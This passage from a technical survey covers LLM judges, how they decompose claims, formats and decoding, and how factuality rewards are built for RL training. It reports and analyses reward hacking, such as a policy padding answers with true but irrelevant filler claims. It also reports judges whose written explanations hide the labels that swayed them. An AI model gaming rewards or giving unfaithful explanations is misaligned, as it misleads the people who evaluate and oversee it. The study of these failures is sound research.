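The ASQA gap could have arisen because the holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main answer-side prompt did not. To test this, Zhang wrote two more versions of each prompt and ran them on 50 ASQA rows. One new answer-side version explicitly required "factual accuracy and completeness". With Opus 4.6, all three answer-side versions scored 78%, while the holistic versions scored between 88% and 94%. Sonnet 4.6 was tested with only the new versions and scored 72% to 76% with the answer-side prompts and 88% with both holistic prompts.

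The holistic prompt still scored higher than the answer-side prompt when output length was limited. With caps of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 86% to 88% with the holistic prompt and 76% with the answer-side one. GPT-4.1 scored 66% to 70% with the holistic prompt and 58% to 60% with the answer-side one.

The test of output keys is more revealing. The answer-side prompt has no field for missing points, while the holistic one does. Zhang combined the holistic instructions with the answer-side field names:

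| Prompt, on the same 50 ASQA rows | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic instructions, holistic fields | 88% | 72% |
| Holistic instructions, answer-side fields | 80% | 62% |
| Answer-side instructions, answer-side fields | 78% | 58% |

Zhang concludes that using the same fields does not remove the holistic judge's advantage, but changing only the fields removed most of it (8 of 10 points for Opus 4.6 and 10 of 14 for GPT-4.1). These differences are four and five rows, so they could be partly chance. They still suggest that field names matter, because the combined prompt did let the judge list missing points under "unsupported claims".

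All the prompts also ask for the verdict before the claim lists. A judge that followed this order without reasoning first gave its verdict before writing any claims. The advantage of splitting the reference may therefore come more from the instruction to look for gaps than from the written list.

### How the label changes the ranking

The ASQA result shows that reference-side decomposition is good at enforcing strict completeness, because the labels define an answer as partial when it omits half of the reference's short answers. The incomplete answers were also built from sub-questions and short replies, so they looked nothing like the complete ones and were easier to spot than real incomplete answers usually are.

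Zhang relabelled 60 rows by hand to see whether the standard mattered. Nine labels changed, all for ASQA answers that the benchmark construction counted as partial and Zhang considered supported. One of these answers was to a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. It gave that date but omitted the date Congress passed the amendment. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct, first by the constructed labels and then by Zhang's.

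| Labels | Approach | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Answer-side | 53 | 49 | 48 |
| Constructed | Holistic | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Constructed | Reference-side | 59 | 56 | 55 |
| Zhang's | Answer-side | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Zhang's | Holistic | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Zhang's | Reference-side | 50 | 51 | 52 |

The ranking reversed for every judge. Answer-side decomposition led the holistic judge by only one or two rows, and the labels came from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. The table shows that a few debatable labels can decide the winner, but it can't establish which method people would prefer.

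Reference-side decomposition also looked too strict on model-written answers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled the full answers as supported and shortened versions as partial. The reference-side judges accepted 19% to 36% of the full answers. Some of the rejections were probably right, since nobody had checked that the full answers covered the reference. The partial labels were unreliable too, because 25 of the 100 shortened versions had lost no text. On these noisy labels, holistic judging beat answer-side decomposition for all three judge models, while reference-side decomposition beat holistic judging only when Opus 4.6 was the judge.

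A good answer about Curie could reasonably leave out where she died, but a strict reference-side judge would mark it down. Before choosing a direction, a developer has to decide whether the reference lists what an answer *must* contain or is one of many good answers.

### Omissions in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a larger test on a different task, writing notes from recordings of medical consultations with AI. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact. A judge scored each note separately, and the researchers measured the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5.

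Eight holistic designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness helped by about 0.05. The researchers then built a pipeline that lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks the note for each one. They also tested a prompt that tells the judge to follow the same procedure in a single call, with room to reason.

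| Judge | Omissions | Added or altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Best holistic design | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| Pipeline that lists the transcript's facts | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| Single call that lists and checks facts, with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 |

The pipeline did better on omissions and worse on additions, as expected from the Curie table. The list accounted for only part of the gain. On a smaller set of notes, a holistic judge's result on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when it was given the pipeline's list but still had to give one overall score. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, gave 0.786.

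Averaging those verdicts loses much of their information. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes a note's score, so incomplete notes still covered 92.9% of the facts on average, compared with 95.3% for complete notes. Fox and colleagues did better by flagging a note whenever a fact graded as critical was missing. At the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, this rule caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%.

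Omissions remained hard to find. On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. The single call caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both nearly always missed an omission when the note mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere.

The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built their test, so the test could have favored it. They answer that a cruder method with different prompts scored about the same on omissions, and that a physician who reviewed ten disagreements blind sided with the pipeline in all of them. But the physician was one of the researchers, and they run this kind of judge commercially. The holistic judges also had no reasoning budget, and adding one raised a plain holistic judge from 0.570 to 0.670, about halfway to the pipeline's score.

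### Rubric items as claims written in advance

A rubric item and a claim from the reference both state something a good answer should contain, and both are written before the judge sees the answer. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) treats them as the same thing, turning each essential piece of information in the correct answer into one rubric item.

The rules for writing them are similar too. The guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, describe "decomposing an ideal response" into criteria that each test one fact and include the expected value. For example, "Says that Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1911" is a better item than "Gives the year of Curie's Chemistry prize", which would require the judge to know the year. Together, the items should contain enough to reconstruct the ideal answer.

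Unlike a split reference, a rubric can also include items that penalize undesirable content. In *ExecRubrics* (2026), each item carries positive or negative points, and the score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive ones. Negative items can cover mistakes that the rubric's author foresees, such as naming Paris as the place of death, but nobody can list every false statement in advance, so an answer with five invented children would still get full marks.

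A rubric can also check how facts are connected. The rubric-writing prompt in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) discourages items that only check "whether A is mentioned" and favors items about causes and connections. An item such as "connects the 1911 prize with the discovery of polonium and radium" would catch the false link to the Physics prize, which splitting an answer can hide.

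Some questions have no fixed list of required facts. If someone asks for dishes made with a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, 2026) handle this with rubric items such as "mention at least 2 of the following". Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, and they classify 98% of them as needing more than a list of single facts.

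GAMUT also separates missing facts from contradicted ones. Its formula for a group of rubric items is

score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

With the nine Curie claims as items, the answer that omits the 1911 prize scores 7/9, or 0.78. The answer that says Paris meets eight items and contradicts one, so it scores (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.60. Under plain recall, the Paris answer scored higher.

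The benchmark then sorts items into three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the two prizes and the two elements are in the top level, being the first to win twice is in the middle, and the dates and places of birth and death are at the bottom. The answer without the 1911 prize now scores 0.55, and the answer that says Paris scores 0.92. These scores match what most readers would want from a short biography, but they depend on someone's judgment about which facts matter.

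The best of 14 models on this benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29.2% of the items and contradicted 4.1%. A judge that checked only the claims in the model's answers would overlook most of what was wrong with them.

### Who writes the list

Reference-side judging depends on a complete reference, and a gap in the reference is as hard to see as a gap in an answer. If the Curie rubric also left out the 1911 prize and the record that followed from it, the incomplete answer would score seven out of seven.

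Even references written by experts have gaps. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one of the two collections, the notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies each, and missing facts were the most common kind.

Models also leave things out when they write the list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.93 when it judged words one at a time but 0.67 when it had to list all the words that fit. Reasoning raised the listing score to 0.98, but it did not reliably help models write tests for code, where they have no simple rule to apply to each case. Models that reviewed answer keys were six to seven times more likely to find a planted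 extra item than a planted omission, so having a second model review a rubric offers limited protection against omissions.

### Choosing what to split

Zhang concludes that what a judge splits into claims should depend on what the label measures. To find false statements, the judge should split the answer. To measure completeness, it should split the reference or use a rubric. To measure both, it should do both and preferably report the results separately, because a single verdict covering both was less accurate on ASQA. If the developer needs only an overall label, a holistic prompt that explicitly mentions completeness takes little compute and is a useful baseline for judging whether the other methods are better.

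The evidence for this rule is strongest where the reference is complete and the omissions are deliberate. None of these studies tested all four approaches on ordinary answers from current models, labelled by several independent people. Zhang's comparison also covers only short question-answering tasks in English, and it measures agreement with labels. A policy in training would adapt to whichever list of claims the judge used. It would leave out doubtful facts if the judge scored claims from the answer, or add unchecked ones if the judge scored claims from the reference. None of these comparisons measured how large those effects would be.

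## Asking the judge for evidence, analysis and a verdict in a fixed format

A program can only count a judge's labels if it can find them in the output. Many developers therefore ask for JSON, a text format made up of named fields. This invented prompt combines the rules from earlier sections into a single call, for a judge that receives its evidence with the answer:

> You will receive a question, an answer and numbered passages. Judge the answer using only the passages, even if you think they are wrong.
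>
> List every checkable claim in the answer. Write each one so it makes sense alone, and do not correct it. For each claim, fill in these fields in this order:
>
> - claim: the claim itself.
> - evidence: whole sentences copied exactly from the passages, each with its passage number. Leave the list empty if no passage is relevant to the claim.
> - analysis: one or two sentences comparing the claim with the evidence. The evidence must be at least as specific as the claim.
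> - label: "supported", "contradicted" or "not_enough_information".
>
> After the last claim, give an overall_verdict: "inaccurate" if any claim is contradicted, "accurate" if all are supported, otherwise "unverified". Return one JSON object and nothing else.

For two of the nine Curie claims, the output should look like this:

```json
{
  "claims": [
    {
      "claim": "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.",
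      "evidence": [
        {"passage": 1,
         "quote": "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867."}
      ],
      "analysis": "The passage gives the same place of birth.",
      "label": "supported"
    },
    {
      "claim": "Marie Curie died in Paris.",
      "evidence": [
        {"passage": 2,
         "quote": "Marie Curie died on 4 July 1934 at a sanatorium in Passy."}
      ],
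      "analysis": "The claim says Paris, but the passage says Passy, a different town.",
      "label": "contradicted"
    }
  ],
  "overall_verdict": "inaccurate"
}
```

The "claim" field shows what the judge assessed, and the number of entries gives T for factual precision. The "evidence" field holds quotations that a program can look up in the passages. This check is still needed because the format can force the judge to write a quotation but can't ensure that it is genuine. The "analysis" field lets the judge compare the two places before it chooses a label, and the program counts the labels.

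The program can also work out the overall verdict from the labels, and a mismatch with the judge's own verdict is a useful warning. The program should do any arithmetic too. *SAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for grading short answers step by step, reports that models gave inflated or biased totals when the scores for each step came first, so its prompt asks for the total first. Having a program add up the step scores would avoid the problem without making the judge give a total before assessing the steps.

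### Why the order of the fields matters

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written. If the analysis comes first, the probability of the output is

P(analysis | prompt) × P(label | prompt, analysis)

If the label comes first, it is

P(label | prompt) × P(analysis | prompt, label)

In the first case, the sentence about Passy can influence the label. In the second, the judge chooses a label before writing any comparison and can't change it later, so the analysis can only justify or contradict it.

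In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues with known problems, such as repetition. Its average score was 5.34 when its JSON output put the reasons first and 3.26 when it put the score first, although the reasons were similar. This shows that order affects scores, but not which order gives better ones. A later section covers the effects on accuracy and training.

Answering one question can also help a judge answer a different one in a later field. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. They rated whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, and then rated the explanation's quality. The study scored each rating by AUROC, the chance that an explanation with workable advice gets a higher rating than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. For one judge, Luna, the quality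 rating's AUROC was 0.94 when Luna rated the outcome first and 0.89 when it rated only quality.

The same study shows that the judge needs a specific question. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and the AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62. Luna reached 0.96 when asked about the outcome. In the analysis field, the judge should likewise make a definite comparison, such as whether the evidence gives the same place as the claim, rather than say whether the claim seems right.

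Models do not always keep to the intended order. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reason in every response on one task. Some judge prompts ask for the verdict first, including those in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* and one in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). The order probably matters less for a model that reasons in hidden text, because it can compare the claim with the evidence before it writes the first field.

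### Four ways to get a fixed format

People often use "structured output" for four different methods:

| Method | What the developer does | What the output is sure to have |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Describes the format in the prompt | Nothing |
| Tagged text | Asks for free text with the label between markers, as in `<label>contradicted</label>` | Nothing, but a program only has to find the markers |
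| JSON mode | Turns on a setting offered by the model's provider | Usually valid JSON, but not particular fields, labels or order |
| Constrained decoding | Supplies a schema, which lists the fields and their permitted values | The structure in the schema, if the output is complete |

Verdicts are hard to extract automatically from free text without markers. The program in *SLMJury* (2026) tries six kinds of pattern in turn, starting with a boxed verdict. As a last resort, it uses the final occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" in the text. That rule would misread "It would be a mistake to call this claim incorrect" as a verdict of "incorrect".

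Instructions alone did not reliably make older judges follow a fixed format. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in brackets or included a JSON object somewhere in their output. Only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble producing even a simple object.

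A well-chosen judge can now do much better. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one judge returned valid JSON in at least 99.99% of 486,620 grading calls. Valid JSON can still lack the needed content. On open-ended questions, about 2% of the judge's responses left the field for the extracted answer empty.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding controls the model's choice of each token. Before the model writes the next one, the decoder takes three steps:

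1. It works out from the schema and the text so far which tokens could come next.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

For a permitted token, this gives

new probability = old probability / Z

Inside the analysis field, almost any text fits the schema, so masking changes little. In the label field, only three values fit. Suppose that the prompt forgot to name them, and that each possible label is a single token. For the claim that Curie died in Paris, the probabilities might be:

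| Label | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| supported | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| contradicted | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| false | 0.30 | 0 |
| not_enough_information | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Before masking, the judge gave 60% probability to a label that rejects the claim. After masking, the most likely label is "supported". The decoder redistributes the probability of "false" among the permitted labels in proportion to their existing probabilities, because it has no information about which is closest in meaning.

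Naming the labels in the prompt largely prevents this, since the judge is then unlikely to write "false". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded masking without any description of the format from its experiments because it produced incoherent output.

A schema can also set the order of the fields. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses one that requires an explanation and then a verdict. With this schema, the share of one judge's verdicts that a program couldn't read fell from about 24% to about zero. The paper traces the failures to a bug in how that judge generated text, so the schema may help other judges much less.

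### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

The dispute began in 2024, when Tam and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku on school mathematics and simple puzzles. They found that format restrictions lowered accuracy, and that stricter restrictions generally lowered it more. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text, 75% when asked for JSON and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

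Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* that the free-text and JSON prompts were not equivalent. He was writing for .txt, a company that sells tools for constrained decoding. One JSON prompt contained the instruction "must use the tool" but did not describe a tool or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompt for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names and ran it on Llama 3 8B. With the rewritten JSON prompt, the model scored 77% with constrained decoding and 73% without it.

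*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) confirmed Kurt's result for Llama but found an exception with GPT-4o-mini. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, that model scored 95% in free text and 90% with a schema. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap, with scores of 93% and 66% respectively. Bad prompts therefore explained much, but not all, of the original loss.

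Later experiments separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing from the request alone. But in one case, masking lowered accuracy on mathematics by 59 points, because GPT-5.4-nano filled the required XML fields with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem.

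A long JSON prompt also gives the model more instructions to follow, which could be harmful by itself. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested this with a prose prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON one. On hard mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
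| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra instructions account for 8 or 9 points of the accuracy loss in the two weaker models, and the JSON format accounts for most of the rest. Haiku lost accuracy largely because it reached its output limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan quadrupled its output limit, so it had a different cause. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so accuracy falls when a task is already almost too hard for the model.

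Scores also depended on how much room the model had to reason. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode and 34% with the long JSON instructions. It scored 10% when forced to reply through a function call, which contains only the values that another program needs. A judge that had to return only a label would be similarly restricted, unless it could reason in hidden text first.

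Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend masking in *Constrained Decoding*. They prove that masking can't lower the chance of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and reasoning stay the same. This follows from the formula above, because dividing a probability by a Z of at most 1 never makes it smaller. In their experiments on ten open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding under the same conditions.

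This seems to conflict with the 1.6-point loss that Lee and colleagues measured, but the two studies score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the expected format. Lee and colleagues use a more forgiving method if the first extraction fails. In the Curie example, a strict program would reject the label "false", so masking would raise the chance of a correct result from 30% to 43%. A forgiving program would treat "false" as "contradicted", and the chance without masking would already be 60%. Both results could therefore be right, because masking helps most when it replaces a parser that would have discarded good answers.

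### The evidence on judging tasks

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics or puzzles. Deciding whether a sentence about Passy supports a claim about Paris takes less reasoning, so a fixed format should hurt performance less. The classification results from Tam and colleagues are consistent with this.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models compare answers to 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and return their verdicts in JSON. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and lowering their reasoning effort did not reduce accuracy. That figure is probably somewhat high, because for 553 of the questions the study took the judges' own verdict as correct on the grounds that at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it. The study had no free-text condition, so it shows that models can judge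 accurately in JSON but does not rule out that the format reduces their accuracy.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) compared JSON and free-text responses on decisions to approve or deny a request, and measured whether an emotional story changed the decision. Across eight models, the story's effect differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two formats. Surprisingly, a program extracted a decision from every free-text response but from only 96% of the JSON ones.

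None of these studies compared the same judge's accuracy on the same claims in both formats. There is little reason to expect a strong judge to lose much accuracy from using JSON with an analysis field. A small judge checking claims that need several steps of inference is more like the models that did lose accuracy, so developers should test it in both formats.

### Writing freely first and converting afterwards

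If a judge does lose accuracy, it can write its analysis in free text and a second call can convert the result to JSON. For the Curie answer, the first call might end with "Passage 2 says Passy, so the claim about Paris is contradicted." The second call would copy each part into its field. Giving the second model only this text, without the answer or the passages, is safest because it then can't judge the claims again.

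In Fan's tests, formatting the answer in a second step recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. Lee and colleagues compared the two-step method with single-pass formatted output across 72 combinations of model, task and format. The two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in 2. Letting the model reason in hidden text before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11.

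The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay, which may be acceptable for a benchmark that runs once. In training, a policy that samples 64 answers for each prompt would need 128 judge calls per prompt instead of 64. The conversion can also introduce mistakes, and Tam and colleagues found that it slightly lowered Llama's scores.

Constrained decoding suits the conversion well because the reasoning is already finished. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, using it for this step raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.8% to 89.9%. Some systems avoid the second call by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, which turns on constrained decoding for the rest of the output.

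### Does the analysis explain the verdict?

An analysis written before the label can influence the label, but may not. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. For example, a judge might reject "Marie Curie died in Paris" because it learned in training that she died in Passy, but quote the passage as its reason. The explanation would be plausible and the label correct. But the judge might also reject the claim when given a different passage that says Paris, and a reader of the explanation would have no reason to expect that error.

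Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues looked for hidden influences of this kind in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). Six judges chose between two answers with made-up labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped only the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the recent label, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. With pairs of creative stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it didn't mention the labels either.

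The explanations could also mislead by citing a factor that had little effect. On the factual questions, 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity, although swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. An earlier test, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that explanations never mentioned labels that changed the verdicts.

The JSON format in Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt put the chosen answer before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting explanations written after the choice, but weaker evidence about a judge that writes its analysis first.

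In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a stricter procedure on pairs of summaries. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and can't edit them later. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, and the scores determine the ranking. The researchers report that this made both rankings and explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. The notes could still be biased, since a judge that sees a label may look harder for faults in one summary. Where possible, it is simpler to remove such labels, including the name of the model that wrote the answer.

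Developers can check whether a judge's labels depend on its analysis by editing the analysis before the judge writes the label. For the Paris claim, they could keep the quotation about Passy, replace the analysis with "The passage confirms that she died in Paris," and let the judge write only the label. If it still writes "contradicted", the label does not depend on the analysis alone.

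## Rewards that count supported claims

GRPO needs a single reward for each answer, and a developer could compute it from the claim labels in several ways. It could be the share of claims that are supported, the number supported, or the number supported minus a penalty for each error. All three would rank the corrected Curie answer, with Passy as the place of death, above the original. They differ in how they reward changes in length, which matters because a policy can change the length of its answers much more easily than it can learn facts such as where Curie died.

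### Building a reward from precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues at Meta started from factual precision, S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A policy can raise this ratio by writing less. Rewarding the number of supported claims removes that incentive but encourages the policy to add filler claims that are true but don't address the question. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article.

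They saw a milder version in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

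Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × B

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail. Its logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less, so going from 8 to 9 adds 0.105 before weighting, while going from 40 to 41 adds 0.024. In the third term, B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The untrained model writes the reference answer and then acts as the judge. The weights λ and μ control the influence of detail and relevance, respectively.

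### Four answers about Curie

A group of four rollouts shows what the first term rewards by itself. The first is the original answer, which gives Paris. The second omits the last sentence, and with it both claims about her death. The third keeps the error and adds five filler claims: "Warsaw is the capital of Poland and lies on the Vistula. France is in Europe. Helium is a gas. The Nobel Prizes are named after Alfred Nobel." The fourth corrects Paris to Passy. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean of 0.860, as in Dr. GRPO.

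| Answer | S | T | S / (T + 1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 9 | 0.800 | −0.060 |
| Last sentence removed | 7 | 7 | 0.875 | +0.015 |
| Five filler claims added | 13 | 14 | 0.867 | +0.006 |
| Corrected | 9 | 9 | 0.900 | +0.040 |

The corrected answer gets the highest reward. Plain precision would give the shortened answer the same perfect score, but the extra 1 in the denominator separates them. The padded answer still contains the error, yet it has a positive advantage. That advantage is only 0.006 and depends on the other answers in the group, but padding also raises the reward by 0.067 over the original answer. This is two-thirds of the gain from correcting the error, and padding requires no knowledge of Curie. With eleven filler claims, the uncorrected answer would score 19/21, or 0.905, more than the corrected answer.

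Filler is also worth more to a worse answer. One extra true claim raises the first term by

(T + 1 − S) / ((T + 1) × (T + 2))

which is 0.018 for the original answer and 0.009 for the corrected one. The same algebra shows when a guess pays. If the policy adds a claim that has probability p of being supported, the expected reward rises only when p is greater than the current value of S/(T + 1). The corrected answer should therefore add only claims that are more than 90% likely to pass, while a poor answer that scores 0.5 gains from anything better than a coin toss.

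The detail term strengthens the incentive to pad. With natural logarithms and λ at 0.01, the order of the four answers stays the same. But with λ at 0.1, the padded answer, which contains the error, ranks first with a score of 1.1306, just above the corrected answer at 1.1303.

The relevance term can reverse this if the judge penalizes the filler. Suppose μ is 0.1, λ is 0, and the judge prefers every answer except the padded one to the reference. The padded answer's advantage falls to −0.069, the lowest in the group, and the corrected answer's rises to +0.065. If the judge prefers all four answers to the reference, each reward rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change.

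### The training set-up

Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had a larger Llama model generate roughly 7,000 questions, modelled on real users' questions and on a set of factual questions. The small model answered some 3,000 of them ten times each, with step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers used the most precise answer to each question as a training example. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning, with four answers per question and a fixed penalty for malformed answers.

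The faster version of VeriScore cuts each check from two minutes to under five seconds. Checking 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, but only 22 hours at five seconds each. To save time, it sends all the sentences to the extractor together, checks all the claims in parallel, and starts each web search without waiting for the previous one to finish. This speed requires a lot of hardware. The models that extracted and checked claims ran on 32 high-end graphics processors, nearly as many as the 40 that trained the policy and generated its answers.

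The researchers used different judges for the final evaluation than for training. They ran the original VeriScore with its own extractor and checker, and had GPT-4o compare each of the trained model's answers with the untrained model's answer to the same question. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. The new judges give some protection against a policy that has merely learned one model's quirks, but training and evaluation both follow the VeriScore procedure, so a weakness in that procedure would affect both.

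### What each term did

Chen and colleagues trained the model with several versions of the reward. The results are averages over six benchmarks of long answers:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
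| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by almost 25 percentage points, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. The number of supported claims also rose, although this version had no explicit reward for detail. Amatya and colleagues show why the formula favors longer answers by rewriting its first term as P × T/(T + 1), where P is factual precision and T is the number of claims. At equal precision, the longer answer gets a higher reward. The effect is slight for long answers. For example, at 70% precision, going from 40 to 50 claims raises the reward from 0.683 to 0.686. The larger incentive is probably to add easy true claims, which raise precision itself,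 as in the Curie example.

Adding the detail term raised precision again, to 74.5%, even though a model that states more facts would normally make more mistakes. Compared with training on precision alone, the average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the additional claims were supported. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. This version would have looked like the best one without the win rate, which fell to 36.9%, the lowest in the table.

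Replacing the detail term with relevance gave a win rate of 54.4%, with precision 1.6 points lower than when training on precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. With all three terms and the higher weight on detail, the model wrote 44.2 supported claims per answer, but filler returned and the win rate dropped below 50%. Under these weights, going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward, while losing 9 more comparisons in every 100 subtracts about 0.009 on average. The training judge was a weaker model than GPT-4o, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but the weights clearly favored more claims over more wins.

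The evidence that the relevance term works depends on GPT-4o's judgments, because the study had no human evaluation. Those judgments were least favorable to answers from the precision-and-detail version, so GPT-4o was not just rewarding detail. The term also leaves some filler in place. In a reproduction attempt covered in a later section, Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies their version generated. A yes-or-no comparison of whole answers can pass an answer that is mostly on topic but contains a few filler claims.

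### A fixed charge for each claim

A share such as S/T can always be diluted, because every true claim makes the existing errors a smaller part of the whole. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a sum instead. Their method, CURE, has the policy reason about the question and then write its own list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate prompt later turns the list into an answer. The reward is

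reward = Σ (z − ε)

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is a fixed charge of 0.6. A correct claim therefore earns 0.4 and an incorrect one costs 0.6. Adding a claim pays if it is more than 60% likely to be correct, whatever else the answer contains, so a poor answer no longer has a lower bar than a good one.

The charge doesn't make filler unprofitable, since a filler claim is almost certain to be true. For the four Curie answers, the sum rewards padding far more strongly than S/(T + 1) does:

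| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the padded answer fails the relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Last sentence removed | 2.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Five filler claims added | 4.6 | +1.2 | −3.0 |
| Corrected | 3.6 | +0.2 | +1.6 |

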